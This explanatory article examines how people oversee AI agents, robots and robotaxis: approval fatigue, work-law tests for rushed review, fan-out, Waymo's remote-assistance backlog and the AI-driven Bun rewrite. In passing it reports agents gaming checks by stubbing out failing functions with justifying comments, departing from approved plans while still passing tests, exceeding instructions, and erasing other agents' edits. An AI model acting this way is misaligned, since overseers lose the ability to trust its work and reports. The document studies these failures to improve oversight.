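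Outside programming tools, teams often build the stops into the system. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The teams interviewed for the study limited the steps because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs were slow. The survey closed in October 2025, and by August 2026 Anthropic was recommending auto mode to customers who wanted to leave an agent running for hours.

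### Complacency and fatigue

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less closely because it has worked well so far. Decision fatigue is the tendency to take less care after making many decisions in a row, and with permission prompts people often call it approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that both affect people who oversee agents, and connect them to what Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared that operator is when the machine fails.

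Taking a break or handing over to a fresh colleague helps against fatigue but does little for complacency, because a well-rested person who has never seen the agent do harm will still expect the next command to be harmless.

To test how well people read permission prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in a test environment. Partway through, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue and complacency could each produce that decline, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands is both more tired and more reassured.

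Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed it. The setting may have contributed, since the testers knew that they were in a study and that the code was not theirs. People might read more carefully when a mistake would destroy their own work.

Anthropic uses the result to justify auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but it also found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It concluded that auto mode was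 no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

People can also check a lot and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks participants had to run but broke one of the written requirements. A billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

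Participants left the defect unresolved in 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory step, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Rerunning an example that contains no refund can't expose a mistake about refunds. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and missed the defect.

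Complacency may also return quickly after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Using the bound to detect nominal review

In Brent's model, a processor takes the same time on a task however many others are waiting, but people under load shorten each review. Someone with 40 minutes and 40 prompts can give each prompt a minute. If 160 prompts arrive instead, they may still finish in 40 minutes by spending 15 seconds on each, and a chart of review latency would show no change.

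A team should not compute W from its own logs alone. Rushed reviews shorten the logged times and lower the computed bound, so the team's schedule always seems feasible. The times have to come from reviews known to have been careful, such as trials in which the reviewer found a planted defect.

With careful times, the lower bound becomes a test. Let cᵢ be the least time in which anyone on the team could review item i carefully. Let W꜀ be the sum of these times and S꜀ the total along the longest chain. If every review had been careful, the work law and the span law would give

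T ≥ max(W꜀/p, S꜀).

If the team finished sooner, at least one review took less than its careful minimum. When all n reviews have the same minimum c, p people can do at most pT/c careful reviews in T minutes, so at least n − pT/c reviews took less than c. For example, if a careful review takes at least 30 seconds and one person clears 200 prompts in 25 minutes, that person can have reviewed at most 50 of them carefully.

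Brent's bound can't be used to detect negligent review, because careful teams routinely finish in less time than it gives. The test must also use the shortest time in which each review could be done carefully, since using average times would wrongly classify fast experts as negligent.

The test can show that review was too quick, but passing it doesn't show that review was careful. In the example with 40 prompts, suppose that a careful look at each takes a minute, so W꜀ is 40 minutes. The prompts took 133 minutes to clear, but the person spent only 13 of those minutes judging them. A better test compares W꜀ with the total time that prompts were in front of somebody. Even this total can mislead, since a person can leave a prompt open and look elsewhere, and is more likely to do so after learning that a manager is tracking the time.

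Some evidence suggests that time is worth measuring. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code after finding the defect, so 10.8 minutes would be far too high a threshold for review alone. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they caught the defect (62% against 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught faults hidden by a working demonstration. One fault was a fix that had silently disabled checks on user input. Another participant decided against a careful review because of a confidently worded summary.

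Many prompts need only a glance. A reviewer who spends three seconds on a request to run a code formatter has done nothing wrong. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said they checked less because the tasks felt unimportant, and the researchers accept that this can be reasonable. Applying one standard for careful review time to every prompt would therefore wrongly accuse some reviewers of carelessness.

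Giving each kind of prompt its own minimum partly addresses the objection. Suppose 36 of the 40 prompts need three seconds each and the other four, which touch a live database, need two minutes each. W꜀ is then 9 minutes 48 seconds, so the reviewer who spent 13 minutes 20 seconds in total passes. But this reviewer spent 20 seconds on every prompt, including the four database prompts. The work law holds for any subset of the reviews, so the team can apply it to those four alone. The reviewer then fails, because the four prompts needed eight minutes in total and the reviewer spent only 80 seconds on them.

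The remaining objection is that somebody has to know which four prompts matter. A reviewer who decides at a glance must still be able to spot the prompt that needs a closer look. Anthropic's test gives little reason to rely on that, because 86% of the testers let through a planted command that was clearly dangerous.

### Fewer gates, better placed

People might review prompts well if they had four to review instead of 40. The rejection rate for plans suggests this, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command and is easier to change because no work has been done yet.

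Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, tried to make reviewing an agent's plan before work starts more useful. Their system presents the plan as a document that lists assumptions, decisions and tests separately, and the developer can comment on or reject each one. Sixteen developers planned one feature this way and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without, including the time the agents spent on revisions. The extra ten minutes is still much less than two hours of unnoticed prompts. With Waypoint, the developers made 20 requests about tests or evidence, against 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 about what the software should do, against 7.

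A gate near the start of a run also fits the evidence on when agents go wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Half of the errors had occurred by 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. If a person had stopped each run a fifth of the way through, about half of the errors would already have been there to find. The rest came later, so approving the plan and then leaving would not be enough. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often such a stop would interrupt a run that was going well.

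However, people can approve plans as carelessly as commands. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped past them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained him to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In the experiment, Waypoint made developers more willing to let the agent work alone, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. The extra ten minutes may have increased their confidence more than their understanding.

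Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, either. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans and checked whether they met the specific commitments that developers had added. The agents met 31 of 33 under Waypoint but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. One agent left out the web and mobile changes in its plan and still passed every test for its feature. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed nevertheless treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.

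The most serious risk of removing prompts is that an agent will do something nobody can undo. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared remote copy, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A plan that said "clean up old branches" would have looked sensible, and the problem was visible only in the command itself.

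Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,500 steps would contain about 12. If each one waited 200 seconds for a person, the gates would add at most 40 minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for a prompt at every step of a single chain. The reviewer would also see only prompts that had a reason to be there. The estimate is an average over very different uses, though, and an agent that manages a company's servers would probably need many more gates than one that edits a draft.

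Mitchell and colleagues favour deliberate friction at a few strategic points and rotating the overseers. Some engineers already vary their approval requirements according to what is at stake. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four automatic sessions open at once and checks on them as needed. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review himself.

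## One person supervising many robots or driverless cars

An engineer who keeps several agents running and turns to each one when it needs attention is doing what robotics researchers call supervisory control. Since the early 2000s, these researchers have tried to work out the fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can handle. Their basic estimate is the work law in another form.

### Neglect time and interaction time

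Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from what happens to a robot when nobody attends to it. Their example is a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets and stops at the first obstacle. Its neglect time, NT, is how long it can run unattended before its performance falls below some acceptable level. Its interaction time, IT, is how long a person needs to get it going again. The robot therefore takes up IT minutes of somebody's attention in every NT + IT minutes, and the fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

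FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot runs for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise an estimated five robots. The operator helps each in turn and gets back to the first just as it stops.

The fan-out estimate follows the same reasoning as the work law. N robots need N × IT/(NT + IT) minutes of attention every minute, and p people can supply at most p minutes, so one person can supervise no more robots than the fan-out. The estimate is an upper limit on the number of robots, just as W/p is a lower limit on time, and a real operator may manage far fewer.

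A high fan-out isn't always good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, but the job also takes longer. Neglect time also depends on the person. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing robots at random and timing them until they got stuck. The figures were too high because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave shorter errands to robots they did not trust.

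### Robots that wait

In the basic estimate no robot ever waits for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. With WT for the total of both, their estimate is

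FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

One minute of waiting in the example cuts the answer from five robots to three.

Brent's bound allows for queues but, as with unnoticed permission prompts, not for an operator who sits idle beside a robot in trouble.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew planned routes on their own, but the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the software, arm and fire the weapons. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven plan changes and one with thirteen. Three people used each of the four versions of the software: a text table, a timeline, a timeline with warnings and advice about busy periods, and a version that armed and fired automatically unless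 the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

An interaction took 82 seconds on average. Queueing waits averaged 35 seconds, and waits the operator had not noticed averaged 264 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else. When they put the waits into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36% for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% for the others.

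The warnings and advice seem to have backfired. People who had them spent so long smoothing out the future schedule that they missed drones needing help now, and they had as much queueing as people with the plain text table. With only three people per version, the ranking of the four versions could easily change in a larger experiment. The difference between 35 and 264 seconds is harder to dismiss, although the unnoticed waits varied enormously.

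One weakness of the corrected formula is that it treats WT as a fixed number, when queues get shorter if the operator has fewer robots. Suppose that four minutes and one minute are only averages, and that the actual times vary at random (following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in queueing theory). An operator who notices every robot at once would then get these results:

| Robots | Average wait in the queue | Share of time the operator is busy | Robots running, on average |
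|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 seconds | 55% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 48 seconds | 69% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 75 seconds | 80% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 108 seconds | 88% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 303 seconds | 99% | 4.0 |

The corrected formula gives a fan-out of 2.8 using the waiting time measured with five robots and 3.7 using the one measured with three. The fan-out equals the number of robots used to measure the waiting time somewhere between three and four, so the correction is reasonable here, but a waiting time measured with one number of robots can't simply be reused for another.

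The table shows no sharp limit. Going from five robots to ten keeps 0.8 more of them running but makes each wait four times as long, which might be acceptable for lawnmowers but not for aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, an operator reaches that level at just above four robots.

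### Switching attention and regaining context

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four steps: choosing which robot to help, regaining context (working out what that robot was doing and what has gone wrong), planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. The first two should take longer when there are more robots. They judged that regaining context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were, but this has proved difficult to test.

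The best evidence comes from races that Olsen and Wood held with groups of eight people. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets hidden in a maze, with cash prizes for the fastest three. (Some earlier participants, paid only for their time, had barely tried.) The robots came in three types with identical controls. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

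| Robot | Standard maze | Maze with fewer obstacles | Standard maze, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off it | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round it | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

They then divided the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out, as a measure of the effort per interaction. On the normal display, this measure was nearly the same for all three robots, as it should be if effort depends on the controls and not on the robot. On the smaller display, people had to scroll to see the whole maze, and the effort rose by 25% to 46%.

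In another race, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, which gave a hint of how much time people spend switching between them. At five times the slowest speed, the robots got stuck much sooner, and people could keep only 1.62 of them moving instead of 4.44. The effort per interaction fell by 28%, which fits the idea that people handling fewer robots spend less time choosing between them and remembering what each was doing. But Olsen and Wood calculated the effort from the fan-out rather than timing it. With the simplest robots, the effort was highest at the top speed, when people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

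The time people take to get oriented after switching has been harder to measure directly. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, define switching time as the time an operator takes to decide which robot to deal with next, and count the time spent getting oriented as part of the interaction. In the drone experiment, the software tracked the cursor, which showed which drone a person was working on but not when they had finished getting oriented and started solving the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore had to leave the time spent getting oriented in the 82 seconds.

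If interactions do get longer as the team of robots grows, better robots will help less than the formula predicts. For example, if an interaction takes 30 seconds plus 6 seconds for every robot in the team, it takes a minute with five robots, and a neglect time of four minutes gives a fan-out of five as before. Better robots that doubled the neglect time to eight minutes would raise the fan-out to nine if interactions still took a minute. But with nine robots each interaction would take 84 seconds, which is too long for the operator to keep up, so the operator could handle at most seven.

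Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security guard's monitor. If the monitor shows each camera in turn, a quick intruder may get past. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, it will show trees on a windy night. They also suspect that the operator could take longer to regain context when software makes the choice, because the operator does not know why it selected a particular robot.

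### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless cars make most decisions without human help. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a person in a control centre. The industry calls this remote assistance. The software keeps driving while the person usually gives advice, which it can reject.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they ran these services. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that if nobody answers a request, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Also in February, Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 human remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

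That is 43 cars per person, far more than anyone managed in Olsen and Wood's mazes, but the two jobs are not really comparable. Waymo told Markey in its letter that the staff answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. Software passes each request to a free person, who answers within seconds on average and then returns to a shared pool. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anybody answers. Some of the 3,000 cars will also be parked or charging at any moment. Rides may be a better measure of the load. There are more than 400,000 a week, or about 34 per hour for each person on duty.

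The 70 people also aren't interchangeable, which Brent's bound requires them to be. A request goes only to someone certified for that type of question, and a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police, so p is less than 70 for any one type of request.

Outsiders can't tell how busy these people are. Waymo told Markey that the number of requests was a trade secret, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff step in. The work law does limit how many requests they can answer. If each request takes 30 seconds of one person's time (an assumption), 70 people can answer at most 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 for each car in a fleet of 3,000.

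Waymo's fleet is growing fast. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) puts it at roughly 4,000 cars in October and relays a report of the planned expansion. At 43 cars per person, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo would have to cut requests per car by 85% to manage with 70 people. The company told Markey that requests per mile had already fallen materially and that it expected further declines.

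### Utilisation and Little's law

Brent's bound is an upper limit on the time needed to finish a single batch of work, but robotaxis send requests all day. This stream of requests has no finishing time, so the useful measure is how long each request waits.

Let λ be the number of requests arriving per minute, s the minutes of work in each, and p the number of people. The utilisation is

ρ = λs/p,

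the share of their time that people must spend working to keep up. By the work law, a team cannot keep up if ρ is above 1, and the backlog then grows for as long as the stream continues, even if nobody is ever idle.

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the wait. If L is the average number of open requests and D is the average time from a request to its answer, then

L = λD.

We can prove the law by adding up in two ways the time that requests spend open over a long period T. There are λT requests, each open for D minutes on average, so the total is λTD. An average of L requests are open at any moment, so the total is also LT. Requests still open when the period starts or ends can make the two totals differ, but over a long period these hardly matter, so L = λD. If 100 requests arrive per minute and 60 are open on average, each stays open for an average of 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds.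 The law holds whatever the pattern of arrivals and whatever order people work in, so a manager can find the average delay by counting arrivals and open requests.

The length of the queue does depend on the pattern. The next table gives the average wait before somebody starts on a request. The figures are for requests that arrive independently at random and take 30 seconds on average, with the same kind of random variation as before.

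| Utilisation | One person | A shared pool of 70 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | almost none |
| 70% | 70 seconds | almost none |
| 90% | 4½ minutes | 1 second |
| 95% | 9½ minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 49½ minutes | 38 seconds |

For one person, the average wait is sρ/(1 − ρ), which rises sharply as ρ approaches 1, so a small increase in load adds far more waiting time at 95% than at 50%. Waits are much shorter with the pool because a request waits only if all 70 people are busy at once. Waymo's shared pool can therefore answer in seconds with far fewer people than if each person had their own 43 cars.

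However, the advantage of a pool depends on requests being independent. A large pool works because when one car needs help, others usually don't.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a person's confirmation before crossing and wait until they get it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that some delayed answers added to the congestion.

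According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

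Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops had causes other than waiting for a confirmation, such as traffic jams and other people's erratic driving. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a city hearing at which officials watched video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. The extra check seemed to add little work per car, but the total became large when hundreds of cars met the same problem in the same hour.

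This can happen quickly. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds per request, so they clear 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive for half an hour, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,800. A request that arrives at that point waits 1,800/140, or about 13 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 45 minutes to clear, which is longer than the surge lasted. Over the full 75 minutes, the backlog averages 900 requests and arrivals average 140 a minute, so by Little's law the average wait is 900/140, or about 6½ minutes.

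Brent's bound is useful again if requests stop arriving. The 1,800 requests are then a batch with 900 minutes of work and a span of half a minute, so a greedy team of 70 people finishes in 12.9 to 13.4 minutes.

These numbers do not reconstruct the power cut. A car waiting for a confirmation does not send another request, so the 829 cars in the area could not have had 1,800 such requests waiting at once. Waymo has not said how many people were on duty that night, and the figure of 70 dates from two months later.

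The requests may not have been independent tasks either. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. The requests would then form a dependency graph, which the dispatch software may not represent. If five cars stand in a line and the front one sent its request last, staff who answer in order of arrival won't get any car moving with their first four answers.

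In the assumed surge, any of three changes would stop the backlog from growing: having 100 people on duty instead of 70, answering in 21 seconds instead of 30, or having the cars send 30% fewer requests. Hurrying people would risk the careless approvals that come with heavy load. Waymo worked on reducing requests. It now has an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. This gives the cars enough context to ask fewer questions, because one human judgement about a district replaces many about single junctions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can also reduce requests. Its letter to Markey says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

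Marking a region works because everyone knows what the problem is. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because cars would meet rubble, crowds and broken roads at once, and no single setting would resolve all their requests for help.

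### From cars to software agents

The same utilisation arithmetic applies to software agents, but surges may be worse. One expired password or broken test server could make hundreds of agents stop within a minute and ask the same question. An orchestrator can also start 300 subagents in a single run, whereas a company needs months to add a thousand cars. The remedies are similar. The team can limit how many agents run at once, or answer a common question once for all of them. However, a general answer, like a broad permission rule in Claude Code, also covers the few cases in which an agent should have stopped.

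Waiting usually does less harm with AI agents than with driverless cars, because an agent waiting for review normally delays only its own task, while a car waiting at a junction blocks the street. A team that reviews agents can therefore accept longer queues and run closer to full utilisation, at least when an agent is not halfway through something like a change to a live database.

Sharing the work among a pool of people is harder with coding agents than with driverless cars, because an agent's question may make no sense to somebody who doesn't know the project. A remote assistant can look at a junction and decide in seconds, without having seen the car before. If a pool is busy 60% of the time with 30-second requests, adding 20 seconds of background reading to each request raises utilisation to 100%, and the team can no longer keep up. Each agent could instead have a regular reviewer who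 already knows its work, but the waits would then be closer to those in the one-person column of the table.

The biggest difference is that interaction time grows with neglect time when someone has to check an agent's work. A robot's operator needs to know where the robot is now and seldom cares how it got there, but a reviewer needs to know what the agent did while nobody was looking. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to regain context and then six minutes for every hour of the agent's work. If the agent runs for an hour at a time, interaction time is 8 minutes and the fan-out is 8.5. If it runs for ten hours, interaction time is 62 minutes and the fan-out is only 10.7. The fan-out stays below 11 however long the agent can work alone, unless people check a smaller share of its work or check it faster.

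Remote assistance also relies on the car to detect that it needs help. Trouble was even easier to detect with the maze robots in the races, because a robot in trouble stopped moving. Olsen and Goodrich saw that progress can mislead, because a robot may be closing in on its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that has misunderstood its instructions keeps producing plausible work and sends no request. It never joins the queue, so the waits calculated from Little's law will be short and the team will look healthy. People have to set the neglect time for such mistakes themselves by deciding how often to look. If they look once an hour, a mistake that could happen at any moment will go unseen for half an hour on average, even if the reviewer always spots it.

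## Checking large AI-written code changes: the Bun rewrite

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite Bun from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun, a large program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. Zig leaves people to manage memory by hand, and he kept having to fix the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to make the change by hand. One person would also need about a year just to read the result carefully, so Sumner had to check most of it in other ways.

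### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. Claude then produced a second document on when the program should free each piece of memory, and Sumner read over both. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448.

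At the peak, 64 copies of Claude ran at once. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The AI reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory while another library was still using it.

The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through Bun's test suite until every test passed on all six platforms. On one version of Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, then merged the code on May 14. At Anthropic's public prices, the model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000.

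For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. For example, when he asked the agents to get everything to compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify it. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions. He says he compared "a lot of the code" himself, but he doesn't say how much.

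### How many readers it would have taken

Suppose a careful reader covers 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, on all 11 days. The work law then gives the smallest team that could have read everything in that time. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The Rust version was longer, as the merge added 1,009,272 lines in all, and by July Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust.

| What people read | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Eight-hour days | Readers needed for 11 days | Readers needed at 200 lines an hour |
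|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original Zig | 535,496 | 1,339 | 167 | 16 | 31 |
| The Rust code in July | 780,000 | 1,950 | 244 | 23 | 45 |
| Everything the merge added | 1,009,272 | 2,523 | 315 | 29 | 58 |

Reading the Rust alone is not quite enough, because somebody checking a translation has to look at the original too.

At this pace, Sumner could have read at most 35,200 of the 780,000 lines on his own, or 4.5%. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, describes the result as a million lines of unreviewed code. He ignores both Sumner's own reading and the AI reviewers. But if review means careful reading by a person, more than 90% of the lines must have gone unreviewed, even if Sumner read for 16 hours a day.

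A team of 23 would also have struggled to start reading early. Sumner's log of commits (saved changes) shows that the agents added about 796,000 lines on May 4 alone, none of which worked yet. The agents spent the next ten days changing that code. Reviewers who started on May 5 would have had to reread much of it, while waiting for the final version would have delayed the merge by another 11 days.

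### Reading speed and missed defects

The figure of 400 lines an hour comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, using software that recorded how long they took and what they found. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 of these reviews. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster, and the article puts the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Conley writes in a blog post on the study that above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

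The Cisco study did not assign reading speeds at random, so it can't show that speed was the cause. Reviewers may have slowed down because they were finding defects and had to write them up. Some of the pattern could also come from dividing the number of defects by the lines read. Conley points out that reviewers seemed to find defects at a steady rate per hour, which AgileConnection puts at about 15. At that rate, somebody reading 300 lines an hour would find 50 defects per thousand lines, and somebody reading 1,000 lines an hour would find 15. If that is right, the number of defects a team finds depends mainly on how many hours it spends reviewing, rather than how fast it reads. The company that analysed the data also sold the review software.

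*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides better evidence, from two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers kept detailed records of their own reviews. Reading speed still made a difference after the analysis accounted for the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in the code. Slow readers can still miss defects, so a team that wants to find most of the rest needs a second reader or another kind of check.

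Before AI, companies sometimes put this much effort into reading. A typical release of Lucent's software for telephone exchanges had about half a million new or changed lines. It needed roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more people, according to *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997). That averages about 330 lines per inspection, within Cisco's recommended limit of 400 lines at a time.

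All these rates come from code that people wrote. Agents may make different mistakes, and their code may be easier or harder to read. The best-known figures on AI and programming measure how fast teams deliver software, not how long they spend reviewing it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* collects several. In the 2024 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, 75% of respondents felt more productive with AI, yet each 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in software delivered and a 7.2% drop in stability. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that developers with AI write more code but that their companies deliver no faster. Slow review could explain both results, but so could poorer code or other bottlenecks.

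In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on code they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, long before an agent could have ported Bun. When METR tried to repeat the trial in 2026, so many developers refused to work without AI that the results became unreliable.

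### Changes that depend on one another

Reading time is only the work. A large change also has a span, because some parts build on others or conflict with them.

Suppose ten agents each propose a change that takes 30 minutes to review. If the changes are independent, ten reviewers can finish in 30 minutes. If all ten changes edit the same file, the other nine no longer fit once the first is merged. They must then be updated, reviewed again and merged one at a time. If each second review takes ten minutes, the span rises from 30 minutes to 120, while the work rises only from 300 minutes to 390. Three reviewers need at least 130 minutes, and no number of reviewers can finish in less than 120. It might be quicker to combine the ten changes and review the combined file once.

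Two minutes after Sumner set his agents to work on all the files, some were running commands that set aside or erased the others' unsaved edits. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. He then assigned the work by file, and later by crate, a unit of Rust code that the compiler handles separately. This kept the agents' work separate and would have let human reviewers work in parallel too.

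Splitting Bun into about 100 crates exposed circular dependencies between pieces of code. A dependency graph of reviews can't contain a cycle, so a reviewer would have had to treat each set of interdependent pieces as one large task or ask for the code to be rearranged. Sumner had the agents work out where each piece belonged and move it.

*Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an AI-assisted analysis of the project's history, describes a less careful way of handling conflicts. When edits from two copies clashed, the agents had instructions to keep one side automatically. This removes the wait, but it can discard an agent's work without leaving a reviewer any trace of it. The analysis also covers repairs for 36 security flaws after the merge. The team dropped three automatic repairs because they introduced new faults or failed to fix the flaw. Each repair needs its own review, which lengthens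 the chain.

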